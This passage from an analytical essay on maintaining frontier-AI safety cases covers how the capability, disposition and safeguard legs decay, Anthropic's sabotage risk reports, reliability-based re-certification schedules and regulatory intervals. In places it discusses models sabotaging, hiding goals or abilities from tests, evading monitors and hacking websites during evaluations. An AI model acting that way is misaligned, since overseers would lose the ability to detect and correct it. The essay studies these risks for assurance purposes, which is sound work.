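| Safeguard | 1.05 months | 1.04 months |
| Capability limit | 2.1 months | 1.9 months |
| Disposition | 4.2 months | 2.9 months |

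The argument expires with its fastest-decaying leg when every route needs that leg. When every route needs the disposition leg instead, the timing matches less closely, because both faster legs may well lapse first. The routes all share every leg in a conjunctive argument and share none in a fully redundant one.

An assessor can find the critical leg by removing each one in turn and asking whether the conclusion would still follow. Anthropic lists 13 claims on which the sabotage argument depends and describes an event that would undermine each, which gives readers much of what they need for this test. Several of the claims could fail for reasons other than a change in the model. One is that many people can see what the model is doing, which would become doubtful if Anthropic used a new model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of it. A reorganisation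 of the company could therefore remove a premise from every route that relies on informal monitoring.

### From the pilot to the August report

Anthropic has rewritten the sabotage argument several times, and the shared capability limit has become more prominent.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | Moderate confidence that Opus 4 cannot reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals (Claim 3) and is limited in hidden reasoning and long plans (Claim 4) | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1) |
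| Dispositions | Moderate confidence that Opus 4 has no consistent dangerous goals | Very low chance of such goals, with a weaker case for unusual situations (Claims 1 and 2) | Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely (Claim 3), with less confidence about particular situations (Claim 4) |
| Safeguards | Formal and informal measures limit the model's behaviour | Modest measures are enough, given the model's limits | Likely to prevent catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment (Claim 5), but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is widespread and undetected (Claim 6) |
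| Stated risk | Very low but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |

The pilot version already combined all three kinds of evidence. Bowman and colleagues found their general points about Opus 4's goals and abilities reassuring but insufficient, so they also examined each pathway separately. An internal team and METR reviewed the work, and both endorsed the stated level of risk while doubting some of the reasoning and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also argued its conclusion would apply to future models within certain limits.

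Some such extension was necessary. Anthropic (2025) finished its main draft on 20 August, drawing largely on evidence available by then, and published the report on 28 October, almost 2.3 months later. Under the running example's illustrative lifetimes, an argument that depended on one capability limit would have expired before publication.

In February Anthropic split the capability limit into two claims. It also became more confident about the model's goals, going from moderate confidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals to a "very low" chance that Opus 4.6 had them. It had also replaced its automatic monitor with one based on a stronger model. The stated risk hardly changed. METR saw unredacted drafts of a separate sabotage report with nearly the same content. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented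 the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

Anthropic organised the evidence differently for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covers background expectations, the monitoring of training, and the abilities that matter for sabotage, including hidden reasoning, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Three days later, Anthropic issued corrections that narrowed parts of the argument, although the model had not changed. It clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the system for monitoring training. It also limited some statements about future risk to failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview.

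In June, Anthropic (2026) first described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "low" in the summary of their system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), then corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the text. By August the rating was "low" again, this time intentionally.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the August argument at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Claim 1 of that argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. In February, two separate claims near the end of the list relied on the same premise.

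The wording also became weaker. In February the model was "very unlikely" to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment, whereas by August models were "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, though these are not quite the same ability. The limit on long-term planning was no longer a separate main claim. The August report uses "misalignment" to mean roughly that something objectionable is influencing what the model does, whether or not anyone can see it. Anthropic was much less confident that its safeguards would cope with widespread, undetected misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects even the claim that they are "somewhat likely" to cope, since nobody is likely to have guarded against a problem that nobody noticed. His objection follows from the shared premise, because a model that can hide bad goals from the assessment can probably get past the monitors as well.

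Anthropic also added the claims that its eight pathways cover the important dangers and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low. Mowshowitz disputes the first claim because Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then prepared for them, so its success with those is poor evidence about a pathway it did not foresee. He also points out that if the risk from deliberate engineering is "low", the total risk can't be "very low". Barrett and colleagues described a similar problem, in which a developer gets a worse score for stating more of its assumptions.

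According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its claims implied a very low risk from naturally occurring misalignment on the eight pathways, but rated the risk low rather than very low because its uncertainty had increased. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In February it had said that an unexpected and egregious act by a model that had passed an alignment audit could undermine confidence in its audit methods, and the incidents in the cybersecurity tests arguably fit that description.

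The discount does not apply to any particular leg. It works like the doubt about assumptions in Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula, which remains however good the individual results are. Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the right rating for much the same reason, even if one accepts the individual claims. He is more sceptical of the safeguards. He says Anthropic relies on noticing bad behaviour, yet it overlooked three cases in which its own models hacked real websites during tests until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

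### When the capability limit is the only leg

In February, Anthropic relied almost entirely on a capability limit for two of the four risks. One was automated research, in which models could speed up a field such as AI or weapons development so much that they upset the balance of power. Anthropic called this risk very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating all the necessary work. The other was the creation of new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called this risk low, with substantial uncertainty, because it judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced groups create them.

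METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's argument about automated research did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic had planned to stop ruling out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Much of the argument therefore depended on the survey of 16 employees and on Anthropic's own judgement.

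By August the measurements were even less useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about an unreleased model than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the new rating for automated research as "low" and describes this as no change, although the February rating was "very low".

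When a test reaches its ceiling, the leg can lapse even if no one has found that the model has become dangerous, because evaluators can no longer use the test to show that it hasn't. Better tests can sometimes restore their ability to show this. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that outside testing by METR produced findings consistent with a low risk.

### Weapons and the switch to safeguards

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has already replaced one leg of its argument with another. It gives its less capable models, up to Claude Sonnet 4, only basic protections because it believes these models could not contribute much to a catastrophe. It supports this belief with a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only internet access scored 25%, those who also had Sonnet 4 with its safeguards removed scored 42%,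 and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The gain from Opus 4 was 2.53-fold, slightly below the 2.8-fold threshold, and every participant's plan still had critical failures. Even so, Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the danger.

For Opus 4 and all models of similar or greater ability, the argument depends mainly on safeguards. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs, outside testers earn rewards for finding ways past them, and Anthropic fixes the weaknesses they find. Anthropic also vets users who need unfiltered access and protects the weights against theft. The models may still be limited in how much they can help, since turning a good written plan into a working weapon is hard, but Anthropic says it is very uncertain how much they would help in practice.

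Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6 and used the Opus 4 results instead. This matters less here because evidence that a model is capable enough to need safeguards still holds for a stronger successor. It would be a serious gap in a capability-limit leg.

Every route now needs the safeguards, so this argument expires with its fastest-decaying leg. The safeguards work only if the filters, the vetting and the protection of the weights all work, because each covers people the others do not. A thief with the weights would not have to pass the filters, and neither would a dishonest user with an exemption. One life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 such exemptions.

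The August report revealed that part of this leg had been missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. Contractors may be less dangerous as a group than the general public, but Anthropic did not know about the gap when it rated the risk as "very low but not negligible" in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the result as a quiet retroactive downgrade.

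The leg had been given too much confidence from the start, so an expiry date calculated from the February figures would have been wrong from the first day. This was not decay, because no attacker had broken the filters and they had not become outdated. The argument also had no other strong leg. A similar gap in the monitoring for sabotage would at least have left the disposition evidence.

### Can disposition evidence take over?

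Anthropic expects the sabotage argument to change as models improve. In its recommendations for the industry, it says a developer's first argument may be simple and rely heavily on capability limits. Later arguments would probably combine tests of ability with monitoring, restrictions on what models can do, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Clymer et al. and Dassanayake et al. go further and expect developers to eventually rely on trustworthiness.

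OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a September 2026 proposal, discusses safety cases for training. A capability limit is an especially poor basis for such a case because training is meant to make the model more capable. An argument that relies on one could be sound at the start of a run and fail before the end.

But disposition evidence cannot replace a claim of limited capability while it still depends on one. If a developer drops the claim "our model is too weak to do this" and relies on alignment tests that are convincing only because the model is too weak to fool them, its safety argument still depends on a capability limit.

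One way to remove the premise would be to read a model's goals directly from its internal workings. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand those well enough for a definitive judgement, and compares the situation to neuroscience, which can't rule out deception in people either. A more immediate option is to test the assessment on models that can deceive. Anthropic has tested its methods on models it deliberately made to misbehave, but these were weaker than Opus 4.6, and it had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or on versions of its most capable models. Success in such tests would raise the level of ability at which the assessment can be trusted, although a still more capable model might eventually exceed that level too.

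## Should re-certification follow the shortest-lived leg?

Re-certification means renewing the evidence for an argument and the judgement that the argument still holds. A developer can renew every leg as often as the shortest-lived one needs, renew each leg at its own interval, or review the argument when a trigger occurs, such as a new model or a published jailbreak. In the running example, keeping a conjunctive argument valid takes 24.5 units a month with one common interval and 15.3 with separate intervals, for the same average risk of an unnoticed lapse. Under either schedule, a sudden lapse can go unnoticed until the next review, so the developer also needs triggers.

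### Tests for hidden failures

Reliability engineers have a similar problem with equipment that stands idle most of the time. An emergency valve may seize months before anyone needs it, and nobody will know until the emergency or the next test. Engineers who follow IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, test for such hidden failures at a fixed "proof-test interval". They also calculate the average probability that the equipment would fail if needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, note that this equals the average share of time the equipment spends out of order.

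A leg of a safety argument can also lapse without anyone noticing. Let *L* be its monthly risk of lapsing and *T* the number of months between renewals, and suppose that each renewal finds any lapse and repairs it at once. The chance that the leg has lapsed rises from zero just after a renewal to about *LT* just before the next one. On average, then,

share of time lapsed and unnoticed ≈ *LT*/2

The safeguard leg has a monthly risk (*L*) of 0.1, so with renewal every month (*T* = 1) it is lapsed and unnoticed for about *LT*/2, or 5%, of the time. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives this formula and recommends it when *LT* is below 0.01. The formula overstates the share of time by more as the interval grows. The exact figure is 4.8% for monthly renewal, and for renewal every six months it is 25%,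 where the formula gives 30%.

Now suppose that an argument holds while either the safeguard leg or the capability limit holds, and that the developer renews both on the same day every three months. If they lapse independently, the chance that both have lapsed *t* months after a renewal is about *L*₁*t* × *L*₂*t*. Averaged over the interval, this comes to

*L*₁*L*₂*T*²/3

or 0.1 × 0.05 × 9/3 = 1.5%. Multiplying the two legs' separate averages, 15% and 7.5%, would give only 1.1%. The true figure is a third higher because both legs are at their oldest on the same day. As NTNU explains, testing two components together makes them statistically dependent even if nothing physical connects them. A failure in one suggests that the end of the interval is near, when the other is also more likely to have failed.

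Staggered testing reduces this effect. If the developer renews one leg halfway through the other's interval, at least one leg has always been renewed recently, and the share of time with both lapsed falls by 38%, to 0.9% in this case. A conjunctive argument gets no such benefit on average, because it fails when any leg lapses and the legs' separate shares of lapsed time add up, but staggering does raise its lowest confidence. If the developer renews all three legs of the running example together every 0.57 months, confidence falls to 90.5% before each renewal. Spacing the three renewals evenly keeps it from falling below about 92.7%.

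A shared cause behaves like a single leg, however many legs it affects, so it contributes its own rate times *T*/2. In the earlier example, a shock with a monthly risk of 0.02 ended every leg. With renewal every three months, it would leave the argument lapsed and unnoticed 3% of the time. After the shock's share is subtracted from each leg's risk, the two legs' independent lapses add only about 0.7%. The standard's formula for two redundant channels, given in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), separates the two contributions in the same way. The formula can be too pessimistic for larger groups. The PDS method, from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, halves the shared term for three redundant components, since an event that disables two of them may spare the third.

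These formulas suit valves better than AI systems. NTNU points out that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures, not systematic ones such as design errors. A jailbreak or a misjudged capability limit is more like a design error. Even for hardware, The 61508 Association warns in *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) that failure rates for similar components often differ from the norm by up to a factor of three in either direction. With an error that large, the true value behind a calculated 5% could be anywhere from under 2% to about 15%. Nobody has comparable records for AI evidence, so the formulas are more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting lapses.

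### The cheapest schedule when every leg is needed

Suppose that renewing the safeguard leg costs 1 unit, the capability limit 4 and the disposition leg 9. A unit could be a week of one team's time. The costs are illustrative, like the lifetimes, though it seems plausible that attacking a filter again takes less work than reassessing a model's dispositions. The developer wants the conjunctive argument to be lapsed and unnoticed for no more than 5% of the time on average. For small doubts, the requirement is

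(*L*₁*T*₁ + *L*₂*T*₂ + *L*₃*T*₃)/2 = 5%

and the monthly cost, with *c* for the cost of one renewal, is

*c*₁/*T*₁ + *c*₂/*T*₂ + *c*₃/*T*₃

Lengthening a leg's interval slightly saves money at the rate *c*/*T*² and adds unnoticed lapse at the rate *L*/2. In the cheapest schedule, the money saved per unit of added lapse has to be equal for all three legs. If it were not, the developer could lengthen one interval, shorten another and pay less for the same result. So 2*c*/(*LT*²) must be the same for every leg, which means that

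*T* = *k* × √(*c*/*L*)

Each interval is proportional to the square root of the renewal cost divided by the decay rate. The constant *k* depends on the target. Writing *U* for the permitted share of time, here 5%,

*k* = 2*U* / (√(*c*₁*L*₁) + √(*c*₂*L*₂) + √(*c*₃*L*₃))

In the running example, *k* is 0.081, which gives intervals of about 8 days for the safeguard leg, 22 days for the capability limit and 47 days for the disposition leg.

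| Schedule | Safeguard | Capability limit | Disposition | Lapsed and unnoticed | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All legs at the interval that suits the safeguard leg alone | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 8.75% | 14.0 |
| All legs at one interval that meets the target | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 5% | 24.5 |
| Each leg at its cheapest interval | 0.26 | 0.72 | 1.53 | 5% | 15.3 |
| Each leg with an equal share of the 5% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 5% | 15.8 |

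The first row follows the shortest-lived leg most literally, and it misses the target. A one-month interval keeps the safeguard leg within 5%, but lapses in the other two legs push the total above the target. A common interval has to account for all three decay rates together, so it must be shorter than any single leg would require.

A 5% average also fits the 90% required confidence used so far. In the last three rows, the doubts add up to 10% when every leg is at the end of its interval, so confidence never falls below 90.5%. It falls that far before every renewal if the legs share one interval, but only when all three happen to come due together if they have separate intervals.

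Because of the square root, a leg that decays four times as fast needs renewal only twice as often if the costs are equal. Unequal costs can reverse the order. If the safeguard leg cost 9 units to renew and the disposition leg cost 1, the developer should renew the disposition leg most often, every 0.41 months, and the safeguard leg least often, every 0.61 months. Separate intervals would then save little, costing 24.1 units a month instead of 24.5. The large saving in the table depends on the fastest-decaying leg also being the cheapest to renew.

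A developer who can't estimate costs could give each leg an equal share of the permitted lapse, as in the last row. This costs only 3% more than the best schedule here, but if the costs were reversed, it would cost 33.8 a month, well above the cost of the common interval.

Eight days is an unrealistic interval for any serious safety evaluation. Anthropic took almost 2.3 months to get its pilot sabotage report from main draft to publication, longer than any interval in the table. If every leg lasted ten times as long, the intervals would be 2.6, 7.2 and 15.3 months, and the amount of testing would fall to a tenth. If the short lifetimes were right, no developer could keep a conjunctive argument valid at 90% by repeating its tests on a schedule. A developer would instead need more durable evidence, an argument with some redundancy, or a weaker claim.

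### The case for one date

Re-certifying every leg on one common date still has advantages. Everyone in the company knows the date, and an auditor can see at once whether the developer missed it. All the evidence also describes the same version of the system, whereas a developer with three schedules may combine a safeguard test of the current model with a disposition study of the previous one.

Even when nobody knows how the legs combine, a common interval is safe if it is short enough for a conjunctive argument, because the conclusion holds whenever all three legs hold. Published arguments often leave their structure unclear, as Anthropic's sabotage argument does. An assessor who wrongly treats such an argument as redundant may leave it for a year when it needed attention within weeks, while one who wrongly treats it as conjunctive wastes money on unnecessary reviews.

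A common interval also protects against a misjudged decay rate. If the disposition leg decayed four times as fast as the developer thought, the argument would be lapsed without anyone noticing 10.7% of the time on the cheapest schedule, which has 47 days between renewals, and 7.1% of the time with the common interval. Developers are most likely to get this rate wrong because dispositions have been measured the least, so nobody has good grounds for the estimate behind the 47-day interval.

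But if one leg is enough, renewing all three every 0.57 months is wasteful. It costs 24.5 a month, while renewing them every 13.2 months costs about 1.1 a month and still keeps the redundant argument above 90%. The developer could also let the other two legs age and renew only the safeguard leg every 1.05 months, for slightly less than 1 a month. This is the only case in which renewing just the shortest-lived leg meets the target at low cost. However, it gives up the protection of the other legs and relies on the developer being able to repair the safeguard whenever a test finds it broken.

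The rule can also direct attention to the wrong leg. A team that must re-certify every two or three weeks can attack its filters again each time, but it probably can't repeat a careful study of the model's dispositions. It may copy the old result into the new document, giving the slow leg a recent date but no new evidence. This matters most when every route to the conclusion needs the slow leg, as with the capability limit in the simplified version of Anthropic's sabotage argument. That argument lasts 1.9 months with no renewals. If the developer renewed the safeguard leg every day, the argument would last only about five days longer. If the developer instead kept the capability limit current and let the other two legs age, the argument would last 8.0 months.

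The first leg to renew is the one whose loss would do the most damage per unit of renewal cost, and finding it requires knowing the structure of the argument. An assessor who doesn't know the structure should choose the common interval, but the extra cost of doing so is a reason to work the structure out.

### Rechecking what legs share

Separate schedules work only if a developer can renew one leg without reopening the others, which is often not possible. For example, a study showing that a model can tell when it is being tested also casts doubt on its capability results, even if they are not yet due for renewal.

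In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid write that new regulations, new evidence and design changes can all challenge a safety case during a system's life, and that engineers must assess how each challenge affects the original argument. They also report that many engineers find this hard. One difficulty is knowing which parts of a long argument depend on what changed.

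In IEC 61508 practice, when engineers stagger their tests and find a fault in one channel, the 61508 Association says they need to test all the channels, in case the cause is common. Each staggered test then also checks for a shared cause, so engineers divide the shared-cause term by the number of channels. In the running example, if the team renews one of the three legs each month, so that each leg is renewed every three months, the shock would leave the argument lapsed and unnoticed for 1% of the time instead of 3%. The gain disappears if the team repairs only the leg it was testing and doesn't check the others. OpenAI's staff did roughly this in July 2026, when they repaired the agents' shared service and resumed the tests.

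The developer can also check a shared assumption on its own schedule. In the redundant argument with the shock, renewing every leg together every 13.2 months leaves the argument lapsed and unnoticed about 12% of the time, almost entirely because of the shock. If the developer also checked the shared assumption every two months and repaired any damage at once, that figure would fall to about 2.4%. The check might be small, such as confirming that the test platform records the outputs the model actually produced. It would help more than renewing any leg early, because every route to the conclusion depends on that assumption.

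To do this, a developer needs a record of which legs rely on which assumptions. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each "defeater", or reason to doubt part of a safety case. The form lists the affected claim, the underlying assumptions, the event that would trigger the doubt, how often it arises, how to monitor it, and the risk that remains after a response. If the cards for several legs list the same assumption, all of those legs need review when it fails. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes software that links monitors to the parts of an argument they affect, so that engineers can verify those parts again without repeating the whole analysis. The software can follow only links that somebody has recorded, and nobody can record a shared weakness they haven't thought of, such as a blind spot in the one model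 that grades every test.

### When the calendar fails

Scheduled renewal limits how long a lapse can go unnoticed, but doesn't prevent one. On average, a lapse goes unnoticed for half the interval between renewals. This is good enough for slow erosion, because a capability limit that weakens a little each month will be only slightly worse at the next test. But a model replaced the day after a quarterly review could run for almost three months on evidence about its predecessor.

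Some lapses are also noticed before the next renewal. IEC 61508 practice separates failures that diagnostics detect from those that only a test can find. A detected failure matters only until it is repaired, so its contribution is its rate times the repair time. Suppose somebody notices 60% of the safeguard leg's lapses at once, because attackers publish their methods or a monitor raises an alarm, and the developer fixes and retests the filter within three days, or 0.1 months. The other 40% stay hidden until the next renewal. The leg could then meet a 5% target on its own with renewal every two months, compared with every 0.8 months if no lapses were detected immediately.

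The saving depends on using both triggers and scheduled tests. A developer that relied on triggers alone would never find the 40% of holes that set off no trigger. After a year without tests, there would be a 38% chance that the filter had a hole that someone was quietly exploiting or that nobody had found yet.

Some lapses escape the scheduled tests. The 61508 Association calls the hardware equivalent "residual" failures, which last until someone replaces the item or tests it completely. Suppose 0.005 of the disposition leg's monthly risk, a fifth of the total, comes from changes that routine tests can't reveal because the model recognises the tests. If only a fuller investigation once a year would find these changes, the leg would be lapsed without anyone noticing for 0.005 × 12/2 = 3% of the time. Running the routine tests every week would not reduce that figure, which is already more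 than half of a 5% target.

A trigger also has to lead to action. When OpenAI received a security alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the staff on call let the test continue. If OpenAI had decided in advance which alerts suspend a safety argument until someone has explained them, the decision would not have been left to people under pressure to keep the test running. Such a rule would also have stopped some tests unnecessarily.

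Companies also can't always see the events that should trigger re-certification. Many build products on a model that another company controls. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, such models can change without notice, so the product's owner can't freeze the version it assessed. The owner could run a small, fixed set of tests every day to detect changes, though they might miss a safety-relevant one.

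### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a more systematic approach. A dynamic safety case connects claims to measurements from the running system, so that the measurements show which parts of the argument need attention. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney blames some of the criticism of safety cases on a perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it". He thinks engineers should use the case to govern their work and update it as they learn.

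*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that an argument was never valid if it needs changing after the system enters service. This view has some merit, since a developer who rewrites its argument after every bad result can make any system look safe. Fixing the indicators and their limits in advance helps, because the developer then has to record that a claim failed before replacing it.

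*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a limit and a stated amount of use over which it is measured. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. One barrier against running off the side switches the network off when the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. In 32 flight tests the barrier failed 8 times, so its estimated reliability was 75%. From this the paper sets a limit of two failures in ten taxi operations.

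They then suppose that operators let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts, to move traffic faster, and that the barrier fails to meet its original requirement in four of the next ten operations. Combining these results with the earlier tests lowers the estimated reliability only to 71%. But the failures also show that runway markings are hidden more often than the safety case assumed, and the estimated chance of an overrun rises by about half, though the formal risk category stays the same. If operators then relax the emergency braking as well, the estimated chance reaches roughly fifteen times its original value and exceeds the approved level, even though no aircraft has left the runway.

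Denney and Pai call this "practical drift", in which people loosen several safety measures for good operational reasons and an accident-free record hides the growing risk. They insist that the indicator keep its original definition when operators change the barrier, because otherwise failures caused by the change might no longer be counted. An indicator of this kind might have helped Anthropic, whose contractors used its models without the biological-weapons filters for almost a year. A count of conversations in which people without an approved exemption bypassed the filters, with a limit of zero, should have exceeded that limit on the first day.

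The aircraft example also shows a weakness in adding new results to old ones. After a long record of good tests, a few bad results barely change the average, even if they mean something has just broken. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, depart from ordinary Bayesian updating for this reason. They divide an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Results within the limit slowly turn uncertainty into belief, and any violation immediately moves some belief into disbelief.

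Herd and Heinemann tested the method on a simulated car that had to detect traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before the simulated drives, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During the drives, a monitor examined ten video frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. If each frame counted as one more observation, three violations in ten frames would lower the estimated success rate from 95.6% to 95.5%. Under their rule, belief in the claim dropped when violations occurred and then recovered slowly.

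Their rule gives up some accuracy for speed, which is sensible when a late response does more harm than a false alarm. It still needs well-chosen limits, and it assumes that each group of frames is independent of the last, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If evidence isn't refreshed, they suggest increasing uncertainty over time without increasing disbelief, which fits the earlier distinction between an old test and a refuted one.

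Work on frontier AI has begun to use the same ideas. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Cârlan and colleagues propose a partly automated system for revising safety cases, which uses "Checkable Safety Arguments" and safety performance indicators to link claims to live measurements. They demonstrated it on an argument about cyber capabilities. Such links are still rare in practice, though. In the same paper, a CSIRO review of 112 studies found that at most 10% connected safety claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions based on it.

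That review also offers a pattern for systems that keep changing. After each update, the developer argues that it followed a controlled process and can reverse the change, that the new version is no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators remain within limits set beforehand. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it and accepts a drop of one percentage point each time, ten acceptable releases can add up to a ten-point decline. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the one it originally assessed.

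AI developers face a harder measurement problem than airports do. Taxiing failures happen often enough to count, but an AI-assisted biological attack should never happen, so developers have to watch for precursors such as attempted jailbreaks, unexplained access to credentials, or a fall in how much of the model's reasoning a monitor can read. A model that gets better at avoiding its monitors may produce fewer alarms. Herd and Heinemann describe earlier work by Ratiu and colleagues, who add monitors to check the indicators. For an AI system, one such check could be planting known misconduct to see whether the alarms go off.

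### Restricting use, substituting evidence or stopping

When a leg lapses between reviews, the developer has to decide whether to restrict use of the system while it investigates. Continuing full use can do more harm than a poor review schedule. In the running example, a leg of the conjunctive argument lapses every 5.7 months on average. If repairs took half a month and the system stayed in full use, it would run without a valid argument for roughly 9% of the time, well above the 5% target, even if the developer noticed every lapse immediately. Lundteigen and Rausand count known downtime as a risk only if the equipment keeps operating during the repair, so a developer that suspends the affected use avoids that risk.

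Restricting use narrows the claim until the remaining legs can support it. If a filter against cyberattacks fails, the developer might withdraw the model's ability to run code, or limit access to customers it has checked. The CSIRO review gives the similar example of a system that is safe within tested limits and otherwise halts, does less, or hands over to a person. Herd and Heinemann suggest excluding particular situations or adding human oversight. But a restriction is itself a safeguard, so it needs some evidence that users can't get around it. It also helps only with harms that depend on the restricted feature, so removing code execution does little to stop a model from giving dangerous advice in plain text.

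The developer may instead be able to substitute other evidence, as Anthropic did for known biological and chemical weapons when it switched from capability limits to safeguards. This is easiest when the replacement is ready before the old leg lapses, since evidence assembled in a hurry is less certain from the start. The developer also has to check that whatever invalidated the first leg hasn't invalidated the replacement too. If a capability limit lapsed because the model had been hiding its abilities in tests, a disposition study using the same kind of test would be a poor replacement.

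In a redundant argument, the other legs can already substitute for one that lapses, unless the cause of the lapse also affects them. If a shared cause is possible, the developer may have to restrict or suspend use until investigators have ruled it out.

If neither a restriction nor a substitute brings confidence back above the required level, the developer has to shut the system down, which it can do only if it controls the system. Nobody can recall released weights, so the argument for releasing them can't rely on shutdown as a last resort. Even for a hosted model, the developer needs evidence that it can shut the model down quickly. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical case, confidence in a one-day shutdown was only 80%.

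Too many stops would create their own pressure. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a fall in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations, so that a system doesn't switch back and forth with every noisy result. That works for a rising rate of small errors, but if an agent is caught attacking a real company, waiting for a second observation would defeat the purpose of the trigger. The developer could set each indicator's waiting period according to the harm that might occur in that time, with no wait for the worst harms.

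## What re-assessment intervals do companies and laws set now?

The rules in force at the end of 2026 mostly set one re-assessment date for the whole argument. Anthropic allows itself at most six months between full reports, the European Union's code of practice sets six months for a company's most capable models, and California asks for quarterly summaries and a yearly review. A six-month interval is easy to justify if any one of three equal, independent legs is enough to support the argument, because each leg then needs a mean lifetime of only about 10 months. If the argument needs all three, each needs a mean lifetime of about 14 years.

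### Anthropic's calendar and triggers

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model that Anthropic offers to the public, plus any internal model it has found to pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. For each model, Anthropic presents its evidence about abilities, behaviour and safeguards and then reassesses the overall risk, so all three legs share one reassessment date.

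A report describes the company as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this rule in July so it could write more thorough reports without having to work in last-minute changes. If two reports come out six months apart, the information in the first can be up to seven months old when the second replaces it.

Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a single model, outside its regular schedule, after either of two events. The first is publicly releasing a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has analysed.

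Neither trigger concerns a broken safeguard. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards it has described, its policy is to record the change, generally in the next Risk Report. Even if Anthropic immediately noticed a gap like the one in the contractors' biological-weapons filters, months could pass before it published a reassessment.

Anthropic continually tests its safeguards against misuse between reports by attacking them itself, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In October 2026 it announced that it had also built an automated attacker and compared its results with those of paid outside testers from April to September. This is closer to what the safeguard leg needs than a report twice a year, but the policy sets no date after which an old test stops counting.

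### From computing power to the calendar

The earliest frameworks tied new tests to growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra hardware. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic set the trigger at a fourfold increase or three months of improvements made after the main training.

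Unlike a calendar, such a clock speeds up when development does, but it misses progress from other sources. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on a set of very hard expert questions rose from about 5% to about 25% within 2025. They attribute that year's gains largely to better methods of training models to reason, with little need for larger training runs.

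Anthropic's three-month interval caused a different problem by pushing its teams towards frequent rather than thorough testing, so the company lengthened it to six months in October 2024. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits finishing one round of evaluations three days late, and says the extra time produced better tests. Google DeepMind dropped its numerical intervals in February 2025 and committed to evaluating its most powerful models "regularly". It said it might test more often if progress used up its safety margin.

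### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

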